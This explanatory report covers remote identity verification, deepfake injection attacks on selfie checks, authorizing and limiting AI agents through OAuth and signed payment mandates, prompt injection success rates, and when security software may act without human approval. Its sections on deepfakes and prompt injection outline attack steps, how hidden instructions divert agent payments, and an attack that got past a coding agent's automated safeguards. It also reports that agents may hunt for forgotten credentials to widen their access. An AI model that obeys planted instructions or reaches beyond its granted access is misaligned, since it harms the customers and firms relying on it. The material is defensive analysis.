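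The EU's digital identity wallet, an app that member states are due to offer by the end of 2026, has to meet the highest of the EU's three assurance levels. People with an electronic ID at that level can use it to set up the wallet. For people whose ID is only at the middle level, "substantial", *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* (European Commission, 2026) allows additional remote procedures to make up the difference. Before the Commission adopted the regulation, the German industry association Bitkom (2026) asked it to name suitable procedures, such as comparing the applicant's face with the official photo in a document's chip.

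The UK's digital identity and attributes trust framework is a set of government rules against which identity services can choose to be certified. It relies on a guide, GPG 45, that sets out how to score each piece of evidence and each check, and how to combine the scores into four levels of confidence. Under the guide, either a trained person or a suitable system can generally do the face comparison. This leaves much of the choice between people and software to the identity service and its auditor.

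The general volume of the NIST guidelines requires an identity service to document every use of AI and disclose it to the organisations that rely on its checks. The service must also tell them how it trained its models, what data it used, how often it updates the models and what results all its tests produced. These duties do not require a person to approve a result. A bank that buys identity checks can cite these duties when it asks the service for evidence, which is useful if the bank will have to answer for a wrongful refusal.

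### Two error rates

The **false match rate** is the share of comparisons between images of two different people that software wrongly accepts as a match. The **false non-match rate** is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that the software wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold for a match lowers the first rate and raises the second.

For one-to-one comparisons, NIST allows a false match rate of up to 0.01% and a false non-match rate of up to 1%. Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply for accounts, that 20,000 of them are impostors, and that the software exactly meets both limits:

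- Of the 980,000 genuine applicants, the software refuses 1%, or 9,800.
- Of the 20,000 impostors, it accepts 0.01%, or 2.

In this example, about a third of the 29,798 people refused are genuine, so staff who assume that a failed face match means fraud will often be wrong.

The figure of 2, though very good, assumes that each impostor shows his own face and holds a stranger's genuine document. A careful thief would buy a stolen passport whose owner looks like him. Relatives are harder still to tell apart. Some countries also let people supply their own passport photos, so an applicant can submit a morph, a blend of two faces that may match both people.

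A forger can get past the face comparison by putting his own photo on a document with someone else's details. The comparison correctly finds a match, so the firm depends on its document check. If 1,000 of the impostors did this and the document check accepted 10% of printed forgeries, 100 would get past both checks. The bank would stop them if it insisted on reading the document's chip.

### An attacker who shows the right face

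Deepfakes cause the opposite problem, because the attacker shows the face of the person he is impersonating. He can do this in two ways. In a presentation attack, he holds something up to a real camera, such as a mask or a screen playing a video. In an injection attack, he bypasses the camera:

1. He obtains photos of the victim and an image of her identity document, or the document itself.
2. An AI tool generates a moving video of her face, or puts her face over his own as he moves.
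3. Software on his device sends this video to the bank's app in place of the camera's picture.
4. The bank's system compares the video with the document photo and finds a match, because both show the victim.

The false match rate measures how often software confuses two different faces. A deepfake imitates the victim's own face, so the better the software is at recognising the victim, the more reliably a good deepfake passes. Checking the passport's chip doesn't prevent this if the thief has the victim's passport, because the deepfake will match the genuine photo stored on the chip.

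Suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 impostors use their victims' faces. NIST requires software to stop at least 93% of presentation attacks, but sets no numerical limit for injection attacks. The injection detection rates below are invented.

| What the 2,000 attackers do | Impostors accepted, out of 20,000 |
|---|---|
| Show their own faces, like the others | 2 |
| Use masks or screens, and 7% get through | about 140 |
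| Inject deepfakes, and detection misses half | about 1,000 |
| Inject deepfakes, and detection misses them all | about 2,000 |

Liveness detection helps against injection, but it was designed to examine what is in front of a camera. If a bank asks the applicant to turn her head, the attacker can turn his own and the deepfake will copy the movement. NIST therefore also requires identity services to look for virtual cameras, emulated phones and jailbroken devices, and to check all submitted media for signs of forgery. It recommends confirming that the picture came from a genuine camera, but concludes that even live capture and liveness detection cannot stop every injection attack.

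ETSI requires accredited laboratories to test defences against injected faces by the end of 2026, and to repeat the tests at least every two years. The Extended level requires a more demanding test than the Baseline level. Because the field changes quickly, the standard also requires firms to keep updating their defences between tests.

### What independent tests have found

In NIST's continuing evaluation of face recognition, the best algorithms reject well under 1% of pairs of good-quality photos of the same person, while wrongly matching one in a million pairs of different people. That is far better than NIST's guidelines require. However, such tests start with usable photos and leave out much of what goes wrong on people's phones.

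Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial identity products on 3,991 people, in a study with the US General Services Administration. One of the better products wrongly rejected 10.5% of genuine users, give or take 4.5 percentage points. This figure covers the whole check, including the document, so it is closer to what applicants experience than a false non-match rate is. At that rate, the system would wrongly refuse about 103,000 of the 980,000 genuine people in the example, instead of 9,800.

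Liveness detection has done worse than face matching. In 2023, NIST tested 82 algorithms against nine types of presentation attack. Some detected two or three types well, but none detected all nine. The algorithms analysed ordinary images without special hardware, and the test did not include injection attacks. The US Department of Homeland Security tested document checks, selfie matching and liveness detection separately in 2023 and 2024, and found wide differences between products. A bank therefore cannot assume that a product that does well at one step will do well at another.

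In 2019, NIST also found that false match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100 between demographic groups. Many algorithms were more likely to confuse two different people if they were of East Asian, West African or East African origin than if they were Eastern European. False non-match rates differed much less. A higher false match rate gives people weaker protection against impostors from their own group, while a higher false non-match rate means they are wrongly refused more often.

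Of the five products that Fatima and colleagues tested, two treated all groups about equally and two did not. One of those two wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often. Controlled conditions seem to narrow such gaps. The Department of Homeland Security verifies travellers with face systems that use official cameras, often with staff nearby, and it reported in January 2025 that these systems worked at least 97% of the time in every demographic group.

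NIST now limits these differences by requiring that no group's error rate be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. If the software wrongly rejects 0.6% of people overall, it may reject no more than 0.75% of any group. The groups must cover sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance. The identity service must use the same threshold for everyone and publish the results. A vendor whose false match rates still differ tenfold would far exceed the 25% limit.

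### Are people better at spotting fakes?

Research gives little support for sending suspected deepfakes to staff for review. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 studies and found that people correctly told deepfakes from genuine material about 56% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. For video, the figure was about 57%.

People also make mistakes with ordinary photos. White and colleagues (2014) found that Australian passport officers accepted the wrong person 14% of the time when the photo showed somebody else, and that experience made no clear difference. The 14% error rate is 1,400 times the false match rate that NIST allows for software, although the tests differed too much for an exact comparison.

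Live video calls have failed in practice too. In 2022, security researchers from Germany's Chaos Computer Club got past six video identification services using open-source software and a little red watercolour. They altered the picture of the identity document, which deceived both human agents and software. One of the researchers gained access to a volunteer's health records.

Software can also use information that a reviewer lacks. A good enough deepfake looks normal on the screen, but software may still find traces of a virtual camera on the phone.

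But forensic specialists can still detect deepfakes better than software. Most of the studies tested ordinary people with no special tools, and Diel and colleagues found that training or AI support raised people's accuracy to about 65%. Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. Leading open-source video detectors scored about half as well on these as on older tests. Commercial detectors did better but still did not match forensic specialists. However, few banks employ such specialists to check people opening current accounts.

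Groh and colleagues (2022) found that people detected deepfakes better when they could see a model's prediction, but that wrong predictions often misled them. An identity service could reduce this effect by having staff record their own judgement before seeing the model's prediction. NIST recommends manual review to catch detection errors, and requires controls against collusion because staff who can approve applicants could be bribed.

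Referring a suspected deepfake to staff therefore adds little if they only watch the same video again. It is most useful if they obtain better evidence, for example by asking the applicant to visit a branch or to let the app read the chip in her identity document.

### When two people must confirm a match

One EU rule does require people to check a face match. Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. A second person who merely countersigns does not meet this requirement. EU or national lawmakers who consider two checks disproportionate can waive the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. The rule takes effect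 on 2 December 2027, along with the other duties for this category of system.

An ordinary selfie check is exempt from the rule because it only verifies a claimed identity. The Act's recitals justify this exemption on the grounds that verification affects people's rights less than remote identification, which can scan crowds without their knowledge. That is a fair reason to treat surveillance more strictly, but it has little to do with the harm a wrong answer causes. Someone who can't open an account because a selfie check wrongly rejects them may be worse off than someone whom a shop's camera briefly mistakes for another customer.

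The law is less clear on services that also search for each selfie in a gallery of known fraudsters, because whether such a search is "remote" is debatable. In the US, NIST requires identity services to do a manual review before refusing anyone because of such a match, since the software may have confused the applicant with a twin.

That review is manageable. NIST allows at most one false hit per 1,000 searches, so the 980,000 genuine applicants would produce up to 980. If two people each spent five minutes on every false hit, the work would take about 163 hours. A European service unsure of its legal position could therefore have two people check each match.

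### After a wrongful refusal

The most useful remedy for a wrongly refused applicant is a different way to prove her identity. If poor lighting or an old passport photo caused the failure, another selfie will probably fail too. ETSI also requires a limit on retries, because unlimited attempts would help attackers.

The American guidelines offer several alternatives. At the middle level, an identity service can post a code to an address it has confirmed with an official source, or have a trained employee compare the faces. It can also use a trusted referee, who is trained to decide unusual cases, such as applicants who are homeless or have recently changed their name. Someone who knows the applicant may vouch for them after passing their own identity check. British guidance also accepts vouching.

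However, most of these routes are optional. NIST recommends, but does not require, that services offer more than one way to verify an applicant and provide referees. Its summary of the changes describes exception handling as mandatory but leaves the method flexible. Services must obtain explicit consent before using biometrics, yet an applicant with no other option has little real choice. The privacy group EPIC criticised an earlier draft and urged NIST to steer agencies away from remote face recognition and towards in-person or live help, arguing that AI would make biometrics easier to fool. The final guidelines kept remote face recognition but added the controls on deepfakes.

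The rules on complaints are firmer. Under the NIST guidelines, both the identity service and the organisation relying on it must have a complaints process that applicants can find and track. They must review the evidence impartially and have human staff who can override an algorithm's decision on a complaint. Outside assessors are starting to check this. Biometric Update's *ATARC publishes implementation guide for NIST SP 800-63-4* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry body, has published certification criteria for the new guidelines.

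In the EU and the UK, data protection law gives people the right to human intervention after a significant automated refusal, but it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reason for it. ETSI lets a service decide whether to tell an applicant why the check failed or only that it did. Withholding the reason keeps attackers from learning which defence caught them, but an honest applicant may not find out that her photo was blurred. A service can usually tell her that her photo was blurred or her document has expired without revealing how it detects deepfakes.

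People who have been impersonated also need a remedy. NIST requires services to send a notice to a confirmed postal address or phone number after every successful identity check, though an email is enough at the lowest assurance level. The notice must include instructions for anyone who did not apply. It may be the first sign to a victim that someone has used a deepfake of her to open an account.

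Appeals also give impostors a second chance. In the example, 19,998 of them fail the face match, and some will call the helpdesk and convincingly claim that their camera is broken. NIST therefore requires organisations to protect the complaints process against fraud. An employee who can override the software should ask for stronger evidence than the applicant has already given, because the caller's voice can now be a deepfake too.

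## How can an agent's authority be verified and limited?

A bank verifies who its customer is. When her AI agent later asks the bank to pay someone, the bank also needs to know which agent is asking, whom it acts for and what it may do. A shop needs the same information before it accepts an agent's order, as does a payroll system before it lets an agent change an employee's bank details. Established standards can provide this information if one company controls both the agent and the systems it uses. The standards for customers' agents are newer and mostly unfinished. Andrew Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. He argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that nobody can yet reliably confirm who or what is behind an agent's transaction.

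An attacker can also trick an agent whose identity and permissions are valid, so the agent's limits have to hold even when it is following the attacker's instructions.

### Why a password or a standing account fails

The quickest way to let an agent into an account is to give it the password. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST security specialists, describes this as already common at home and at work. A bank, for example, then cannot tell the agent's actions from the customer's. The agent can attempt anything the customer can, even if she only wanted it to check her balance. To end its access, she has to change her password.

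Companies more often give an agent a standing account with an API key, a long string of characters that software sends instead of a password. The key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who finds a copy can use it, even when the agent has no work to do. NIST warns that developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Suppose a manufacturer gives its finance agent a permanent account that can read invoices, edit suppliers' bank details and send payments. An attacker who manipulates this agent can make it replace a supplier's account number and then pay the new one, without any other access. Both steps will look like ordinary work. The trade site Enterprise Security Tech reports similar scenarios in guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, in which a compromised agent approves payments while the audit logs look normal. The agencies recommend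 giving every agent its own identity and narrow privileges.

Running the agent on an employee's laptop, under the employee's login, has the same drawbacks. If the agent deletes a folder, the company's records will show that the employee deleted it.

### How delegated access works

Delegated access gives the agent a pass of its own. Most systems use OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. Suppose the woman in Leeds wants an agent to pay her electricity bill, up to £150 a month:

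1. The agent's app sends her to her bank's own login page, so the agent never sees her password.
2. The bank shows her what the agent wants to do, and she approves it.
3. The bank issues a token, which is a signed digital pass. It names her as the account holder, the agent as the party acting for her, the permitted action, the system that should accept the pass, and an expiry time perhaps ten minutes away.
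4. The agent sends the token with its payment request and proves that it holds a secret key matching the token.
5. The bank's payment system checks the signature, the expiry time, the key and the permitted action. It pays the bill or refuses.
6. Next month the agent gets a new token, unless she has withdrawn her permission.

Basic OAuth does not do all of this. Many tokens carry a broad permission such as "payments", and anyone who steals one can use it until it expires. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token include the payee and the amount, and another called DPoP adds the proof in step 4. A bank that says it uses OAuth may have adopted neither extension.

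Giving a token a short lifetime offers only limited protection, because software works quickly. An agent that sends one payment a second could send 600 before a ten-minute token expires, so the bank also has to limit the number or total value of the payments.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, identifies which agent is acting when a company runs the software itself. When a program starts, a local service checks what it is and where it is running, then gives it a short-lived cryptographic identity. The program therefore doesn't need a stored password that someone could copy. The manufacturer's payment system can use this identity to verify that it is communicating with the finance agent the company installed, but the check doesn't detect whether text in an invoice has caused that agent to do something else.

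Agents increasingly pass work to other agents. If each uses its own account, a later agent can have more authority than the first. A draft standard called Transaction Tokens passes details of the original permission along with the task, so the company can prevent this.

### NIST's concept paper

In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a part of the US standards agency NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products, proposed a project on AI agents' identities and authority. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) described the project and listed OAuth and SPIFFE among the standards it might use. They invited comments by 2 April on questions including how agents should prove their authority for a particular action, how to link that action to a person's approval, and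 how to limit the damage after a prompt injection.

The hardest part of limiting an agent's authority is probably giving it the least access it needs when nobody can predict what it will need. An agent that investigates a late delivery may have to look at the order, the courier's records and the customer's emails. If the company grants access to everything in advance, the agent has far more than it usually needs. If the agent has to ask an employee each time, employees soon approve requests without reading them.

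The project covers agents that work inside organisations. The paper excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, and so leaves out the case that worries banks and shops most, which is a stranger's agent visiting their websites.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Two industry coalitions asked for records that clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did (summarised in Kotz, *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). SpruceID, which sells identity software, stressed firm boundaries on an agent's capabilities, because these limit the damage even after someone has hijacked the agent.

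NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence) announces a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. The NIST specialists' post draws on the comments to warn against relying too heavily on human approval, because agents that keep asking for permission train people to click "allow". The demonstration was still only planned in November, so companies have a list of suitable standards but no tested NIST design to copy.

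NIST concedes that businesses have little control over the identity of a consumer's agent and may struggle to tell the agent from a human. It expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy to use.

### How a signed mandate travels with a purchase

Payment companies are trying to solve this problem for shopping. The most detailed public design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms supported it, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced that it was donating the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, so that no single company would own it. The current version, 0.2, reorganises the original mandates.

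A mandate in AP2 is a digitally signed file. The signature shows whose key signed the file and reveals any later change. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two types:

- The **checkout mandate** covers what the agent may buy. The shop receives it.
- The **payment mandate** covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card. It goes to the customer's wallet provider, the shop's payment processor and, where necessary, the card network.

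The split protects the customer's privacy because the card network can check a payment without learning what is in the basket. It also creates a weakness, as the example below shows.

Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains limits, such as a maximum price, and a closed one covers a particular purchase. If the customer is present, she looks at the finished basket and approves the closed mandates herself. If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she approves open mandates in advance. The agent later signs the closed mandates and must present them with the open ones, so that the other parties can compare the purchase with her limits.

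She gives her approval on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, such as a screen in her banking app. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not allow a language model to run this screen, because the agent could otherwise show her one thing and have her sign another.

How well a mandate proves the customer's consent depends on whose key signs it. The customer can sign with a digital credential that her bank or another issuer has put in her phone's wallet, or the company that provides the agent can sign for her after she approves the mandate on screen. The second arrangement is easier to set up, but everyone else then has to rely on that company's word that she consented, even though its own software may be at fault.

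### One pair of shoes, up to £200

Suppose the woman in Leeds wants a particular pair of walking shoes, in brown or black, from Northgate Shoes (an invented shop). She will pay up to £200 and gives her agent 24 hours to buy them. The documentation has a very similar example, with $199 trainers, a $200 cap and a limit of one shop and one hour.

1. The agent drafts the two open mandates. Her approval screen shows the shoes, the quantity, the shop, the price limit and the deadline, and she confirms with her fingerprint.
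2. At two in the morning, the shop cuts the price to £189. The agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed description of it.
3. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that basket.
4. Her wallet provider compares the payment mandate with her limits and releases a payment token that works only for this purchase.
5. The shop compares the basket with the checkout mandate and passes the token to its payment processor.
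6. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this basket, and the payment goes to her card issuer for approval.
7. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts, which could later serve as audit evidence.

| Who checks | What they check | What they would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet provider, and card network if involved | Signatures, expiry, amount and payee | A £210 payment, another payee, or an order after 25 hours |
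| Shop | Signatures, expiry, product and quantity | Two pairs, or a pair of sandals |
| Shop's payment processor | That the token belongs to this basket | A token stolen from a different order |
| Card issuer | Available money and the risk of fraud | A payment that looks suspicious for other reasons |

Suppose a product review contains hidden instructions, and the agent tries to send the £189 to someone else. The agent can sign a closed payment mandate naming the new payee, but the wallet provider will not release a token, even if nobody has noticed that the agent was fooled, because the payee is not on the list the woman approved. The agent cannot add the payee to the list, because that would invalidate the signature. A thief who copies the mandate cannot use it either, because it works only with the agent's key.

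Even with a mandate this narrow, the protection has two gaps. A manipulated agent could try to use the same open mandate for two orders at once. AP2 forbids the agent to sign a second order until it has a receipt rejecting the first, but it assigns this duty to the part of the agent that runs on a language model, which is the part an attacker manipulates. The wallet provider, network and processor may reject overlapping orders, but they are not required to. If none of them does, the £200 limit applies to each order instead of the total.

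The other gap is that the agent drafts the mandate. If someone manipulates the agent before the woman approves anything, her screen may show the name "Northgate Shoes" beside an impostor's web address. Her only defence is to notice the address, because once she approves the mandate, the impostor's sale will pass every later check.

### The same mandate for any shop

Suppose she keeps the price limit but lets the agent buy the same shoes from any shop, so that it can look for a bargain. A fraudster has copied Northgate's website, including its product codes, and offers the shoes for £149. He has also opened an account with a payment processor.

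The agent finds the copycat shop and places an order. The wallet provider releases a token because the signature is valid, the amount is below £200 and the payee is not restricted. The processor confirms that the token matches the basket. The fraudulent shop is responsible for checking the product. The wallet provider normally cannot check it instead, because only the shop receives the checkout mandate.

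Every check passes and the payment is well documented, even though the woman is paying a thief. The mandate only caps her loss. The card issuer's fraud model may still stop the payment, and she can dispute it when the shoes don't arrive.

The cap is still worth having. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* presents it as the answer to this kind of manipulation because it limits the loss if an agent chooses badly. It limits the loss for each customer, but the total loss depends on how many agents make the same mistake. If 10,000 people had given their agents a mandate like this and the copycat fooled 5% of the agents, he would collect 500 × £149, or £74,500, before anyone complained about a missing parcel.

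The rules can also test only what software can look up, such as a product code, an amount or a date. When an instruction is too vague for a shop to check, such as "comfortable shoes from a reputable shop", AP2 allows the shop to bring the customer back to approve the basket.

### How the other designs differ

AP2 is designed to constrain agents without requiring trust in them, and it leaves other systems to determine which agents to admit. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, helps shops make that decision. An agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a published key to tell a recognised shopping agent from an unknown bot. Visa sets spending limits separately, through controls on the card token that the agent uses.

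Mastercard also registers agents and issues them special card tokens. It has worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the customer asked for. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes Verifiable Intent and AP2 as contributions to a common foundation for payments by agents.

OpenAI and Stripe designed their Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases where the customer is present. In the original version, she saw the basket in ChatGPT and confirmed it. Stripe then issued a payment token limited to one shop, a maximum amount and a short period. This restricts the payment about as well as a narrow AP2 mandate does. But the shop gets no statement signed by the customer, so it relies on OpenAI's account of what she approved. In March 2026 OpenAI scaled back this in-chat checkout and let shops use their own checkouts.

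| Design | What it mainly shows | What limits the spending | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | What the customer approved | Signed mandates that several parties check | Version 0.2, under development at FIDO |
| Visa | That the network recognises the agent | Controls on the card token | Live agent payments since July |
| Mastercard | That the agent is registered, and what the customer approved | Card token plus a signed record | Verifiable Intent also at FIDO |
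| OpenAI–Stripe | That the order came through the platform | Payment token for one shop and amount | In-chat checkout scaled back |

A purchase might use several of these at once. Zinc's *What Is AP2?*, a guide from a company that sells ordering software, notes that AP2 authorises a payment but does not place the order. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) also expects layers of standards to coexist, and advises merchants not to wait for one standard to win.

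The companies are also trying to make their designs work together. The FIDO Alliance announced two working groups on 28 April 2026 (PPC Land, *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*). According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Google, OpenAI and CVS Health chair the group on how people delegate to agents, and Mastercard and Visa members chair the one on payments. Ant International, the payments company that grew out of Alipay, is working with both card networks to connect their protocols (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). Meta, Sierra, Stripe, Walmart and others have started another open standard, on how personal agents deal with businesses (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026).

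EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip on payment cards, has released a draft framework for card payments made by agents. It would let the parties to a payment see what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Banks may gain most, since card issuers do not routinely receive that information today.

Customers are already shopping through AI agents without waiting for ways to verify and limit the agents' authority. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that shopping has been the most common use of Meta's Muse agent so far, and that purchases average more than $200.

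### How often prompt injection works

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the web pages it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot always tell which parts to obey. Developers are getting better at training models to ignore planted instructions, but measured success rates vary greatly.

In January 2025, NIST tested an agent based on a Claude model. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but the best new attack that specialists developed against that model succeeded 81% of the time. An agent that resists known attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks designed specifically for it.

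Dziemian and colleagues (2026) reported on a much larger public competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These averages include many clumsy attempts. An attacker needs only one text that works and can then reuse it. In September 2026, Willison (2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 5 in "auto mode", where automated safeguards decide which actions the agent may take without asking the user. Rehberger put his success rate at 80%. In a few runs, the agent noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but the safeguard blocked the attempt.

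There are fewer tests of shopping agents. In late 2025, Microsoft researchers built a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace, in which agents chose and paid businesses on behalf of customers. With three of the models, including GPT-4o, prompt injection diverted every payment to a malicious business. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the attacks. A bank that receives an order from a customer's agent usually won't know whether the agent's model is vulnerable to such attacks.

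*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping agent that used AP2 and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Planted text could change which product the agent ranked first and make it disclose customers' private data. Signed mandates do little to prevent either, because an inferior product at an acceptable price satisfies the mandate and a leak of personal data involves no payment.

Most of these models already have successors, which may well resist attacks better. But even an attack that succeeds only 0.5% of the time would give the attacker control of 50 of every 10,000 agents that read his text.

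### Putting the limits outside the model

AP2 assumes that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. Whoever checks a mandate must therefore use deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input and cannot be persuaded to change it. The same approach works for any agent that can spend money or change a setting.

A spending limit must be enforced somewhere the agent cannot change it, such as in the payment system. A payment system that rejects anything above £200 will do so whatever the agent has read. If the limit is only an instruction in the agent's prompt, the model weighs it against everything else it reads and may not follow it. A second model that reviews the agent's actions may catch mistakes, but Rehberger's result shows how far an attacker can get past automated safeguards. The agent must also not hold the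 credentials for raising its own limit. Removing an action from the agent's list of options is not enough to prevent it, because NIST warns that agents may look for forgotten credentials or exploit weaknesses to gain more access.

The most useful limit on the manufacturer's finance agent is to separate permission to pay suppliers from permission to change their bank details. The agent may pay suppliers using the bank details on file, but only an employee, logged in separately, may change those details. A forged invoice can still cause the agent to pay a real supplier too early or too much, but can't cause it to pay into a new account. A daily cap on total payments would limit the overpayments.

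The code that signs payments should also be separate from the model. If the model can reach the signing key directly, a manipulated agent can sign anything. AP2 suggests having fixed code examine each closed mandate before signing it.

Tight limits make an agent less convenient for the customer. An agent that may buy from only one shop cannot find a bargain elsewhere, and one that asks about every new shop brings back the problem of people approving requests without reading them. As a compromise, the woman in Leeds could let her agent spend up to £200 at shops she has used before and up to £40 at any other shop, and approve anything larger herself. The copycat would then get at most £40 from each order she did not look at.

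Card networks could help limit agents to shops that have taken card payments for a year without unusual complaints, a rule that most customers cannot apply themselves. AP2 lets developers add new types of limit, and a party that does not recognise a limit must treat it as failed. The network would have to keep the list of shops and take responsibility for its mistakes, and honest new shops would lose sales.

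## Which security actions may an AI system take without approval?

A spending cap limits the losses from a hijacked shopping agent, but software in a security operations centre (SOC) is harder to limit because it is useful only if it can cut off machines and accounts across the whole company. No general law in the EU, the UK or the US lists the security actions that need a person's approval, so companies mostly decide for themselves. They commonly let software quarantine an email or isolate a laptop, because an analyst can reverse a mistake within minutes. They require a person's approval to shut down a payment system, because a mistaken shutdown can do more damage than the attack.

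### How far each action can be undone

The table runs roughly from the easiest action to undo to the hardest. Practice varies between companies.

| Action | Undoing a mistake | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | Reopen it, if anyone notices in time | Often automated for familiar, harmless patterns |
| Quarantine an email | Release it | Automated |
| Isolate a laptop | Reconnect it remotely; the employee loses some working time | Often automated when the software is confident |
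| Suspend an account | Restore access; missed deadlines and failed jobs remain | Often automated for ordinary staff, with approval for administrators |
| Block a supplier | Restore the connection, then clear the backlog | Approval |
| Install a patch | Remove it, if the machine still starts | Automated on phones and browsers, tested and approved on important servers |
| Shut down a payment or industrial system | Restart it in stages; missed payments or physical damage may be permanent | Approval, usually from someone senior |

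An AI system should be allowed to close alerts without approval only if someone checks its decisions. When software wrongly quarantines an email, the person expecting it complains, but when software closes a real alert, nobody complains and the intruder stays in the network. A security operations centre that lets software close alerts should therefore reopen a random sample for review, as a bank should with its money-laundering alerts.

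The target matters as much as the action. Suspending a receptionist's account for an hour is a nuisance, but suspending the account that runs the payroll overnight may leave the whole staff unpaid. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a framework for judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality and predictability as well as its reversibility (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Reach is the factor companies most easily overlook. A patch that is safe to try on one laptop may not be safe to install on every machine in the company.

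### When to act before anyone looks

Suppose the SOC's software sees signs of an intruder on a laptop at three in the morning. It can isolate the laptop at once or wait for an analyst. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *C* the cost of isolating the laptop by mistake, and *L* the extra loss from waiting if there really is an intruder. The reasoning is the same as for declining the £400 camera payment, so acting at once is cheaper when

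*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The rule counts *C* only when the alarm is false, because an analyst who confirmed a real attack would isolate the machine anyway.

With invented figures, the threshold varies enormously:

| Situation | *C* | *L* | Act at once if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, slow reply from the analyst | £20,000 | £200,000 | 9% |
| Laptop, quick reply | £20,000 | £20,000 | 50% |
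| Payment server | £2 million | £200,000 | 91% |
| Payment server that an intruder is about to encrypt | £2 million | £10 million | 17% |

The software should isolate the laptop even if the alarm is probably false. If an intruder could do no more harm on the payment server than on the laptop, the software should shut the server down only when it is nearly certain that the alarm is real. Often, though, an intruder could do more harm on the server. If he is about to encrypt it, waiting could cost £10 million, and the software should shut it down if the chance that the alarm is real is above 17%. Requiring approval for every payment server shutdown would then be expensive, and the company would do better to have someone who can approve a shutdown on duty at all hours.

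Whether to require approval also depends on how quickly the analyst replies. If the £200,000 loss builds up evenly over an hour and the analyst replies in six minutes, *L* is only £20,000. A company could reasonably let its software isolate laptops without approval at night, when analysts may take longer to reply, and require approval during the day.

Software can often take a milder action than a shutdown. Suppose *p* is 40% for the payment server and *L* is £200,000. Shutting it down has an expected benefit of 0.4 × £200,000 − 0.6 × £2 million, a loss of £1.12 million. Blocking only the server's connections to unfamiliar addresses might prevent £120,000 of the damage and cost £30,000 if the alarm were false. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × £120,000 − 0.6 × £30,000, or £30,000, so the software should block those connections and alert someone. Microsoft's Defender already does something similar.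 It can isolate an ordinary device automatically, but for the servers that handle everyone's logins it can block particular kinds of traffic and leave the rest running.

This works only if *p* is a real probability. A team can treat a model's score of 90 as a 90% chance of an attack only after checking past alerts with that score and finding that about nine in ten were genuine. Many teams have too few confirmed attacks to check this for their most important servers, where the figure matters most.

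### What the rule leaves out

An attacker may want the shutdown. If a bank's software turns off any payment server that seems compromised, someone who wants to stop the bank's payments only has to make the server look compromised. Account lockouts have had this weakness for decades, since anyone who knows an employee's username can lock the account by entering the wrong password several times. In these cases the attack is real, so *p* is close to 100%, but the rule still leads to the wrong decision. A better definition of *p* is the chance that acting would prevent the loss. Even then, an attacker can study what triggers the response, so a company should be especially reluctant to automate any action an attacker might want to trigger.

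The rule treats each laptop separately, but one faulty detection rule can raise the same false alarm on 500 of them at once. At £20,000 each, that costs £10 million, and probably more if a whole department stops work. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook a core Windows file for a virus and disabled computers around the world. A cap can limit the damage. For example, the software might isolate up to 20 laptops an hour and then need a person's permission to continue. A real outbreak would also reach the cap, but by then someone should be looking at it.

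Containing an attack can make it harder to investigate. Turning a machine off wipes its memory, which may hold the only trace of how the intruder got in. Disconnecting the machine from the network, physically or through software, preserves the memory but may still warn an intruder who controls other machines.

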